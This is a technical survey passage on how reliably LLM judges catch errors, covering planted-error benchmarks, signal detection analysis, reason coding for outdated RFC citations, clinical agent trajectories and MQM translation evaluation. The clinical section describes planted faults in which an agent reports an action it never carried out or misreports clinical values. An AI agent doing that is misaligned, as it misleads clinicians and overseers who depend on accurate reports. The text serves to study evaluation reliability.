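GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its own answers according to instructions for each category. Seventeen graduate students compared the damaged versions with the originals, because GPT-4 Turbo sometimes described an error without inserting it, and some of its changes did no harm. The students repaired the failed attempts and set the harmless changes aside as controls, to which the researchers added paraphrases. The final set had 1,884 damaged answers and 516 harmless edits.

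Planted errors that nobody has checked would distort the results. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also uses deliberately corrupted answers, and reports that about 92% of a manually checked sample were really spoiled. A perfect judge tested on such a set could appear to miss several per cent of the errors.

Doddapaneni and colleagues tested three ways of judging. The judge scored one answer on its own, chose between the original and the damaged copy (with ties allowed), or scored an answer against a reference, for which they used the undamaged original. The five judges were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for evaluation. All are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

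| Way of judging | Long-form errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless edits that affected the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no rubric | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| Score, with rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Choice of two, with a named quality and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 28% |
| Score, with reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

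In the first two rows, a miss means that the damage did not lower the score. In the third, the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a miss unless it chose the original both times. In the row with a reference, they counted only full marks as a miss, which makes that row look better than it would if they had used the same definition throughout.

According to the paper, even the best models missed over half of the errors on average. This slightly overstates the failure rate of GPT-4 Turbo without a rubric, which missed 904 of the 1,884 errors, or 48%. With a rubric, it missed 67%.

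Some error types were much harder to detect than others. Without a rubric, GPT-4 Turbo missed only 10% of the coherence errors but 80% of the spelling errors and 75% of the errors in the order of events. With a rubric, it missed all 71 errors in the order of events and 68 of the 69 missing facts. It was good at checking calculations, but without a rubric it missed 44% of the errors where the working was correct and only the final answer was wrong.

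Masking was clearest when the planted error was a false assumption about the request. When GPT-4 Turbo chose between two answers under the rules in the table, it preferred the damaged answer in 65 of 81 pairs and the original in two. In most other categories, its misses were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

### What the explanations added

GPT-4 Turbo also explained its scores, so Doddapaneni and colleagues checked whether the explanations mentioned errors that the scores did not reflect. They took the explanations for damaged answers that had lost no marks and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each one reported a mistake. Without a rubric, 140 of the 904 explanations did. Counting these as detections would have lowered the share of missed errors from 48% to 41%.

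In those 140 cases, the judge apparently detected a fault but did not lower the score. In the other 764, there is no sign that it detected anything. The count of 140 may be too high, because GPT-3.5 Turbo checked for any reported mistake, and the judge may have reported something other than the planted error.

When the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo which quality to assess, it reported more errors in its explanations, but its scores did not necessarily change. For factual questions, that quality was whether the answer contained invented content. The judge then failed to mark down 356 answers with factual errors, but it mentioned a mistake in its explanations for 111 of them.

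### Harmless edits and false alarms

A judge that lowered scores at random would still "detect" some planted errors, so the test also includes harmless edits, which should not change the score. Without a rubric, GPT-4 Turbo registered 43% of long-form errors but also changed its score on 29% of harmless edits. With a rubric, those figures fell to 15% and 4%. The judge may catch more errors without a rubric only because it changes its scores more often overall.

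Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that a judge's impression of how bad a text is varies along a bell curve, that an error shifts the curve, and that the judge deducts marks when the impression passes some threshold. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") is the size of the shift in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. A judge that cannot distinguish damaged answers from sound ones has a $d'$ of zero, however many errors it appears to catch. For long-form errors, the results are:

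- Without a rubric: $z(0.43) - z(0.29) = -0.176 + 0.553 \approx 0.38$.
- With a rubric: $z(0.15) - z(0.04) = -1.036 + 1.751 \approx 0.71$.

So the judge that missed 85% of the errors was better at distinguishing damaged answers from sound ones. It missed so many because its threshold for deducting marks was much higher. It was also better at distinguishing them for the other three groups of errors. For factual errors, for example, $d'$ is about 0.45 without a rubric and 1.14 with one.

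This comparison is rough. The harmless edits span all four groups, and a paraphrased maths solution is a poor control for a spelling mistake in an essay. The published figures also don't separate harmless edits that lowered the score from those that raised it. If half of them raised it, the false-alarm rates would be 14.5% and 2%, and $d'$ would be about 0.88 without a rubric and 1.02 with one, so the rubric would still help, but not by much.

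The rubric judge has a higher $d'$ but still misses most errors, so it isn't useful as it stands. In principle, lowering its threshold would help. With a $d'$ of 0.71, it would detect 56% of long-form errors instead of 43% if it accepted the plain prompt's false-alarm rate of 29%. But the rubric's scale ran only from 1 to 3, which left little room for small deductions. Doddapaneni and colleagues tried a scale of 1 to 5, and detection improved only slightly.

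Counting the harmless edits also changes the ranking of the judges that had a reference. Llama-3-70B hardly ever gave full marks to any answer. It gave them to no more than 5% of the damaged answers in any group, which looked almost perfect, but also to only 13% of the harmless edits. For long-form errors, its $d'$ is about 0.75, below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.97, even though GPT-4 Turbo missed far more of these errors. Prometheus 2 did worse still, giving full marks to 44% of all damaged answers and only 38% of the harmless edits.

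(The published figures for Llama-3-70B without a reference also need correcting, because some of its miss rates exceed 100%. Recalculated from the counts of answers that it scored, it missed 77% of long-form errors, 87% of factual errors, 74% of instruction errors and 65% of reasoning errors.)

Even with harmless edits, the results with a reference probably overstate how well the judges perform. The damaged copy was made from the reference, so the judge could look for differences between two nearly identical texts. A developer's reference would normally be a different correct answer, and many open-ended questions have no reference answer.

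Later test suites still include harmless edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines rewrites that clearly violate the rubric with changes of format, wording and length that should not change the score. *MAWILE* (2026) applies such changes to the judge's instructions as well as to the answers, and specifies in advance how each change should affect the verdict.

### Planted and natural errors

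A paired test lets the tester compare two scores, which ordinary users can't do. If a planted error lowers the score from 9 to 8, the test counts it as detected, but someone who saw only the 8 would have no reason to suspect an error. Planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. He and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic errors cover real ones poorly.

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, go further and argue that artificial mistakes cannot show how well a model detects errors in realistic settings. Their benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and any errors in them are the models' own. The answers come from three tasks: writing maths problems that meet set requirements, checking every part of a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an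 answer. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for models but where people can identify errors objectively. Fourteen experts marked the answers, spending about six minutes on each answer, and found errors in 62% to 63% of GPT-4's answers, depending on the task.

Twelve models then had to say whether each answer contained an error, without an error-free version to compare it with. The table shows how many of GPT-4's erroneous answers each of two models found. The human figures come from experts who checked a sample of 35 answers per task.

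| Task | GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | Claude 3 Opus | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing maths problems | 60% | 36% | 82% |
| Checking claims against evidence | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Deciding whether a question has an answer | 13% | 26% | 86% |

When GPT-4 reported an error, it was right 88% to 95% of the time, so its main problem was that it reported too few errors. Five repeated verdicts, a majority vote among several models and written evaluation steps all failed to improve detection. On average, the twelve models found more errors when asked to detect errors than when asked whether the answer was valid, but the wording made little difference for the strongest models.

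These detection rates are lower than most of GPT-4 Turbo's on FBI without a rubric, but that does not prove that natural errors are harder to find. The tasks were different, the judges gave a yes or no instead of a score, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which GPT-4 often fails. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a natural error may come from a gap in knowledge that the judge shares, whereas a model that plants an error on request presumably knows the correct version. Consistent with this, GPT-4 found 55% to 87% of Llama 2's errors, depending on the task, a much larger share than it found of GPT-4's, although Llama 2's errors may also have been more obvious.

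Planted errors can still be good enough for choosing between judges. *SANE* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates paired tests for whatever quality a judge is supposed to score. For faithfulness to a source, its tests ranked 11 judges in nearly the same order as their performance on errors that people had labelled. The rank correlation was 0.85, compared with only 0.10 for tests from the *Judge Reliability Harness*. How well planted errors predict performance on natural ones therefore depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Even a correct ranking does not show how many natural errors the best judge will miss.

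### Newer judges

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025 on 2,092 pairs of short answers. The questions cover medicine, law, science, maths, logic and general knowledge. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a flawed counterpart to a correct answer, with one of four planted errors:

- an invented fact;
- a reversed logical relation, such as swapping cause and effect;
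- an overclaim, which turns a qualified statement into an absolute one;
- an omitted condition, such as a medical contraindication or a legal exception.

Another call to GPT-4o rated how subtle each error was, and the researchers had it rewrite the ones that were too obvious. The judge saw both answers and had to pick the better one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Most judges did so well on these pairs that it was hard to tell the judges apart. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro make 139 harder pairs by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

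| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omitted condition | Harder pairs, all errors | Harder pairs, omitted condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 76% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 72% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 68% | 57% |
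| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 51% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall but the worst at noticing omitted conditions in the ordinary pairs. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest overall, was among the best at noticing them. Someone who picks a judge for medical advice by its average accuracy could therefore choose one that is relatively poor at noticing a missing contraindication.

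On the harder pairs, five of the seven judges preferred the answer with the omission more often than not. Only 30 of those pairs involve an omission, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy runs from 23% to 52%, so it may have been no worse than guessing. The paper's quality checks also did not have people confirm that the "correct" answer was still better after Gemini had weakened it and improved its rival, so the judges may have had good reason to prefer the rival in some pairs.

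Length could also hide an error. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the flawed answers to about twice their length without removing the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged both the plain and the padded version of a pair correctly 93% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 62% of the time.

Choosing between two answers is easier than scoring one, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how often a score would fall. GPT-4 Turbo with a rubric had a $d'$ of 0.71 and missed 85% of long-form errors when it gave scores. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with that $d'$ would pick the sound answer from a pair 69% of the time. By the same conversion, a judge that picks correctly 97% of the time would miss about 18% of the errors when scoring if it had a false-alarm rate of 4%.

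The results also depend on which model plants the errors. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, using the same instructions. GPT-4o rated these errors about as subtle as the earlier ones, yet every judge did worse on all four error types. For invented facts, accuracy fell by 22 to 40 points, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22 points on errors it had written itself. The ranking of the judges stayed the same for invented facts but changed considerably for omitted conditions.

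## Outdated citations and clinical actions: whether the judge objects for the right reason

Doddapaneni and colleagues counted a planted error as detected whenever the damaged answer scored lower, regardless of what the judge objected to. Under that rule, a judge that takes off a point for tone gets credit for catching a wrong date.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong reason. Twelve models reviewed 114 faulty chip designs, written as code, and a correct version of each, seeing one version at a time. Two LLM judges then compared the explanations for all 1,309 correctly flagged faults with the real defects, and a person checked every explanation that the judges thought described a non-existent defect. Across all models, 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained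 only 41%, so nearly half of its correct flags came with a reason that was wrong or too vague to count.

Li and colleagues had seven judges choose between pairs of short answers, and also checked the judges' explanations. On pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, GPT-4o-mini gave a relevant reason for 75% of its correct choices. But it chose correctly so rarely that it made a correct choice with a relevant reason on only 20% of all the pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 86% and 77%. The 75% is very imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 25% to 100%), but the gap between 75% and 20% shows why explanations need to be scored over all the items, not just the correct choices.

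### Citing a replaced standard

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built a test solely around the error of citing a document that a newer one has replaced. The documents are RFCs (Requests for Comments), the numbered series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, and when, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

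The researchers drew 48 replacements from the index. For each one they wrote questions of the form "As of date D, which document specifies T?" and answers that each cite one RFC. For example, RFC 6312, on the new internet addressing system in mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. An answer that cites RFC 6312 as the current document in October 2026 is therefore wrong. Each such fault has three correct counterparts:

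| Item | What the answer cites | Judge that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, after its replacement | One that misses the error |
| Control | The new RFC, on the same date | One that objects to everything |
| Date control | The old RFC, on a date before its replacement | One that objects to old documents without comparing dates |
| Decoy | A different RFC, which a newer one amends but does not replace | One that objects whenever a newer document on the subject exists |

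The judge saw the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer RFC. The researchers removed any sentence from the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. (In two cases the new RFC's title still gave it away.)

The judge then returned a verdict and a list of findings. In each finding, it named a document and gave one of six reasons for objecting: the document was out of date, it did not exist yet, it did not address the question, the answer misstated it, the evidence did not support the answer, or there was some other problem. A planted error counted as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC and objected that a later document had replaced it. Scoring the judge's reasons in this way is called reason coding.

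On correct answers, the researchers counted findings of any kind and, separately, validity findings, which are complaints that the RFC was out of date or did not exist yet. These are the results, out of 48 items in each column:

| Judge | Faults: any finding | Faults: right reason | Controls: any finding | Controls: validity finding | Date controls: validity finding | Decoys: validity finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
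| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

On the faults, reason coding changed only Claude's count, by one. On the controls, without reason coding, Gemini would seem to raise false alarms on 46% of answers that cite the current RFC, and Claude on 40%, although neither ever flagged the RFC as out of date. Shah and colleagues suspect that the question provoked these objections, because it uses the old document's title while the answer cites a document with a different number and sometimes a different title.

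In a pilot study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the citation, without either abstract. It objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for 11. Counting every objection as a detection would have produced a detection rate of 100%, although the model identified the error less than half the time.

A judge can also give the right reason out of habit. In the pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults for the right reason, which is about as good as the strongest judges. But it also made validity complaints about 43 of the 48 date controls, where the old RFC was still current, so it evidently objected to old documents whatever the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer passing, cut these false alarms to five.

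The decoys suggest that the judges may be using a subtler shortcut, treating a similar title as evidence of replacement. Every decoy that a judge flagged had nearly the same title as the newer RFC. Gemma caught 29 of 33 faults where the two titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 where they differed. This shortcut is reasonable for RFCs but might fail for contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the original. Some of the flagged decoys are also debatable. All four judges objected to a citation of RFC 6810, which is still in force, but RFC 8210 describes a newer version of the same protocol. A reader who asked which document specifies the protocol might well prefer the newer one.

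### When the evidence includes a faulty record

Developers often give a judge a record of which documents are in force. With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, but so would a simple lookup with no language model. Shah and colleagues therefore deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The judges still had both abstracts. The table shows how many of those 24 faults they caught:

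| Judge | Abstracts only | With "in force" | With "no replacement recorded" | With "in force" and a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than without it, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The judges made no complaint at all about most of the faults they missed. The literally true wording "no replacement recorded" recovered few of the lost detections.

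The warning worked much better for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the record but no warning, GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 decoys. Adding the warning raised that to eight, the same number as with the abstracts alone. So the judges probably went back to relying on the abstracts instead of weighing them against the record.

The list of reasons can hide the fact that a judge has detected a fault. When the researchers added an option for a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults. Under the original list, it had passed 23 of the 24 without comment. The other judges chose the new option for at most three faults, so its absence from the original list does not explain their silence. The researchers added this option after seeing the main results and tried only one wording.

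### Unsafe actions in health records

The evidence matters even more when an error leaves no trace in the final answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studied LLM agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) that look up laboratory results, record vital signs and order drugs in a simulated electronic health record system. Ghafouri collected 193 correct sequences of actions, some from agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. Six open models judged every sequence separately.

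The main measure is paired discrimination,

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty sequences flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

If the judge sees the same thing in both cases, the expected value of $\Delta$ is zero, however many faulty sequences it flags. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), whose design Ghafouri adapted, gives an example from a simulated customer support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories, although it could not have detected any of them because these faults leave the reply unchanged.

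Ghafouri asked the judges to check each step and varied what they saw. The table separates errors that change the agent's final answer from those that don't.

| What the judge saw | $\Delta$, answer unchanged | $\Delta$, answer altered | Correct sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
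| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Across all the errors, adding the responses raised $\Delta$ by 0.39. False alarms fell by 32 percentage points at the same step, so most of the gain probably came from judges no longer flagging correct sequences rather than from finding more errors. Detection rates alone would therefore greatly understate the value of the responses.

For misreported clinical values, adding the responses alone raised $\Delta$ by 0.64, because a judge has nothing to check the value against without them. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered $\Delta$ by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation made the false value look supported.

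The next table shows the judges' detection rates when they had all this evidence. It compares them with the rates for the benchmark's own grader, which has reference answers, and for a rule-based checker.

| Planted error | Number | Judges, on average | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
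| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 49% | 100% | 70% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The 95% for skipped laboratory checks overstates how well the judges separated errors from correct text. $\Delta$ for these errors was at most 0.74, so the judges must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals. Averages also hide differences between judges. MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge flagged all nine.

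The judges also had to name the type of error. Among the errors they flagged, their labels reached an F1 of 0.76 averaged over the error types, so some flags came with the wrong diagnosis. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe". In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the health record but did not treat this as a reason to flag the sequence. Reading the explanations can therefore reveal errors that a judge detected but did not flag, as well as remove credit for flags that were correct only by luck.

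Ghafouri used short tasks in one simulated system, and each faulty sequence had only one error. Errors may be rarer in practice than in this test. If one sequence in a hundred were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

### Quoting the faulty passage

A long document gives a vague complaint more chances to be right by luck. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by requiring the model to quote the passage it thought was wrong. The researchers had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce 713 altered versions of machine learning papers, each with a planted error meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. Five models then looked for the errors. Each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and no passage could be longer than the longest one affected by the error, so a model could not succeed by quoting the whole paper.

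To compare a quoted passage with a faulty one, the researchers used

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word edits needed to make them identical}}{\text{number of words in the longer passage}}.$$

If a model quotes a 20-word sentence with four words wrong, for example, $S$ is 0.8. A quote counted as a match if $S$ was above 0.5 or if an LLM judge gave a positive verdict. The researchers also compared runs of whole sentences, so that quoting part of a longer faulty passage could count as a match. This automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

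GPT 5, the best of the five models, quoted a faulty passage first in 9% of the altered versions, within its first three passages in 19%, and within its first ten in 39%. It typically returned nine passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four and found 20% of the errors. The number of passages a model returns therefore affects its result. All five models are now old. After a model planted the errors, Xi and colleagues discarded any that the same model could find, so the rates are lower than they would be for a random set of errors.

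A model can quote the right passage without understanding the error. Under the FLAWS rule, a model that quotes a false claim but criticizes its grammar gets full credit. In the RFC test, each answer had only one citation, so the reason was enough to identify the error. A test on a long paper has to check both the passage the model quotes and the reason it gives.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three LLM judges to check whether each review described the planted error. They also had the reviewers assess clean copies of the papers, which FLAWS did not do. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 81% of those in 15 machine learning papers. On the clean copies, under 10% of complaints from most reviewing systems were judged clearly false. Mathematical complaints were much less reliable.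 Among the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Zubeldia and colleagues' results on misrepresented citations again show that access to evidence can help a judge find errors. Their system, Skepthical, which has to read each cited paper, found 47% of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, reading the papers gave no clear advantage, and they suggest that the models already knew that field's literature better than that of astrophysics.

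### Designing the test

A tester should first check that the error is visible in the evidence the judge receives. If that evidence is the same for the faulty and sound versions, the test can measure only how often the judge objects. The evidence should also have the same kinds of gaps as the evidence available in actual use, because a test that gave the judges a perfect record would have made all four judges of the RFC answers look almost faultless.

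The judge should give its reason before its verdict. When Mahmud asked for the verdict first, models contradicted themselves in 15 responses. Gemma 4, for instance, labelled a design correct and then explained why it was faulty. When the reason came first, all 15 verdicts were correct. The tester can then compare the reason with the planted error, using a list that has an option for reporting conflicting evidence.

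Controls without the flaw are still necessary when the judge's reasons are coded. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 detected all 22 planted flaws of one kind, but also rated the clean version a medium or high concern in 18 of the 22 pairs. A useful control shares as much as possible with the faulty version. After subtracting the false-alarm rate on date controls from the rate of right-reason detections, GPT-5.5 scores 96 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 32B scores −2, although their detection rates differ by only eight points. With the decoys as controls, GPT-5.5 scores 79, because the decoys test for a different shortcut.

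## Translations: asking the evaluator to mark each error

Xi and colleagues made models quote the passage they identified as wrong. Translation researchers ask human annotators to do the same. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks every error in a translation. Unlike most LLM judges, MQM calculates the score from these marks with a fixed formula. Anyone who doubts the score can look up the errors behind it.

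### How MQM works

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM for research on machine translation. In their version, a professional translator reads the whole document and marks up to five error spans in each segment, which is usually about a sentence. Each span gets a type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. The penalties are:

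- 5 for a major error;
- 1 for a minor error, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation;
- 0 for a matter of taste;
- 25 for a segment too garbled to mark in detail.

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, from 0 (perfect) to 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings of translation systems and clear differences between the systems. This weight does not measure how much harm a major error does.

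MQM only adds up penalties, so good style cannot offset a mistranslation in the same segment, as it could under compensatory scoring. But averaging over a document's segments can still hide a major error, as averaging over error types did in MESA.

Researchers moved to MQM because simpler ratings had given misleading results. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, had been collecting single scores from 0 to 100. In 2020 its crowdworkers rated one professional Chinese–English translation below all eight machine translations that Freitag and colleagues later re-examined. Under MQM, the same translation scored better than all eight, with an average penalty of 3.62 against 5.03 for the best machine translation. But much of this improvement came from using better raters, since professional translators who gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6 also ranked the human translations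 first. Their scores for individual segments correlated only moderately with MQM, at about 0.5.

### GPT-4 as the annotator

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) uses GPT-4 as the annotator. The prompt follows the guidelines for human annotators and includes the same three worked examples for every language pair. GPT-4 receives the source and the translation, but no reference translation, and lists the errors with their types and severities.

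Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA-MQM mainly by checking whether its scores ranked translation systems in the same order as human scores did. On WMT's 2023 data, it ordered 96.5% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 85.9% for BLEU. But a ranking can be right when many of the marks are wrong. An earlier version of the prompt included an error type for local conventions, such as currency and date formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned 32% of its marks to this type, including one on "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation from Czech. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the type, about half of these marks moved to other types and the rest disappeared. The accuracy of the ranking hardly changed across 15 languages (78.6% to 78.4%), although it fell by about three points on WMT's 2022 data. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a narrow list of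 error types can miss real errors, while a very broad one often adds false marks.

In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) tested error labels directly by tagging passages in Chinese–English translations and having GPT-4o, with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, name the type and severity of each tagged error. In a set with equal numbers of major and minor errors, GPT-4o rated 64% of the tagged passages major and 19% minor. It labelled 43% of them mistranslations, when only about 10% were. In another set, half the segments contained no error, and GPT-4o recognised none of these as error-free.

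Since the model did not have to search for errors, this experiment does not measure how many it would find. The tags may also have suggested that something was wrong. Kim suspects that another cause is the lack of a "no error" option for severity in the prompt. Kim's own evaluator, RUBRIC-MQM, scores each span out of 100 using a rubric. With it, the share of "major" labels that were correct rose from 62% to 76%, but it still recognised only 12% of the error-free segments, and its error types were no more reliable.

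### Precision and recall for error spans

Researchers test the evaluator's marks by comparing them with a human's. Recall is the share of the human's marks that the evaluator also made, and precision is the share of the evaluator's marks that the human also made. F1 combines the two.

Suppose a German notice says that the ferry does not run on Sundays and that dogs must be on a lead. The translation reads "The ferry does not run on Saturdays, and dogs must be leashed up." A human and an evaluator mark it as follows:

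| | Major error (penalty 5) | Minor error (penalty 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | "Saturdays" | "leashed up" | 6 |
| Evaluator | "The ferry" | "dogs must be leashed up" | 6 |

The evaluator's total and error count match the human's. But the evaluator missed the mistake that would leave someone waiting at the pier, and marked a correct translation as an error instead. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) defines a measure that exposes this. Major recall is the share of the human's major errors that the evaluator also marked, whatever severity it gave them, and in this example it is zero.

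Precision and recall also depend on what counts as the same mark. Suppose the evaluator complained that the German mentions only one dog, while the human found the wording about the dogs clumsy.

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 1 of 2 marks (50%) | 1 of 2 marks (50%) |
| Shared characters | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Same underlying error | 0 of 2 marks | 0 of 2 marks |

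*HiMATE* (2025) uses a rule between the first two, requiring the overlap to make up a set share of both spans. With a threshold of 50%, the two marks about dogs would not match, because the overlap covers only two of the evaluator's five words.

According to *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026), WMT's 2025 rule gives overlapping characters full credit if the two severities agree and half credit if they differ. But *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that when a translation is perfect, an evaluator that wrongly marks a single character gets an F1 of zero, the same as one that marks a long passage.

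### ORBIT and the detection of major errors

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, studied how the design of an LLM evaluator affects the errors it marks. They used 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 source passages. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in each translation and rated them from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. The researchers compared each evaluator's marks with those of each of two linguists and averaged the results. They scored the third linguist the same way to provide a human comparison. Two marks matched if they shared at least one character, and each mark could match only one other.

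The researchers varied the instructions, the worked examples, the model and the number of calls to it in turn. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.393 without examples and averaged 0.370 with examples from WMT's public annotations. Two examples from a set that several linguists had marked and then reconciled raised the F1 to 0.448.

This work produced a family of evaluators called ORBIT. ORBIT-SC uses short instructions, two reconciled examples and a single model call. In ORBIT-MC, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each mark the translation, and Claude then merges their reports. In the table, GEMBA-MQM and ORBIT-SC both run on GPT-5.4. The assessors are native Russian speakers with good English but no training in translation.

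| Evaluator | Recall, major errors | Precision, major errors | Recall, all errors | Precision, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65% | 65% | 47% | 44% |
| Assessors | 56% | 63% | 39% | 47% |
| WMT's own annotators | 27% | 63% | 12% | 62% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 45% | 51% | 25% | 43% |
| ORBIT-SC | 75% | 64% | 52% | 46% |
| ORBIT-MC | 82% | 71% | 60% | 46% |

With the same model, ORBIT-SC found 30 percentage points more of the major errors than GEMBA-MQM did. A poor detection rate may therefore be due to the prompt as much as to gaps in the model's knowledge. ORBIT-MC covered more of the major errors that one expert had marked than a second expert did.

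These figures probably overstate ORBIT's performance somewhat. The researchers chose its design using the same 600 translations, and the matching rule favours evaluators that mark a lot of text. On a separate set of 600 translations, ORBIT-MC made 8.1 marks per translation, while experts working alone made 5.6. ORBIT-MC still kept its lead on older data in other languages. In English–German translations, it found 62% of major errors, while a second human annotator found 49%. In Chinese–English, it found 68% and the annotator found 63%.

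Popov and colleagues also tried two other matching rules. One gives partial credit in proportion to the shared characters. For the other, GPT-5.4 decided whether two marks described the same error. These are the F1 scores for the third expert and for ORBIT-SC running on two different models (the expert's partial-credit score follows from the published changes in recall and precision):

| Evaluator | Any overlap | Partial credit | Same error, according to GPT-5.4 |
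|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 0.455 | 0.402 | 0.531 |
| ORBIT-SC on Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.473 | 0.368 | 0.541 |
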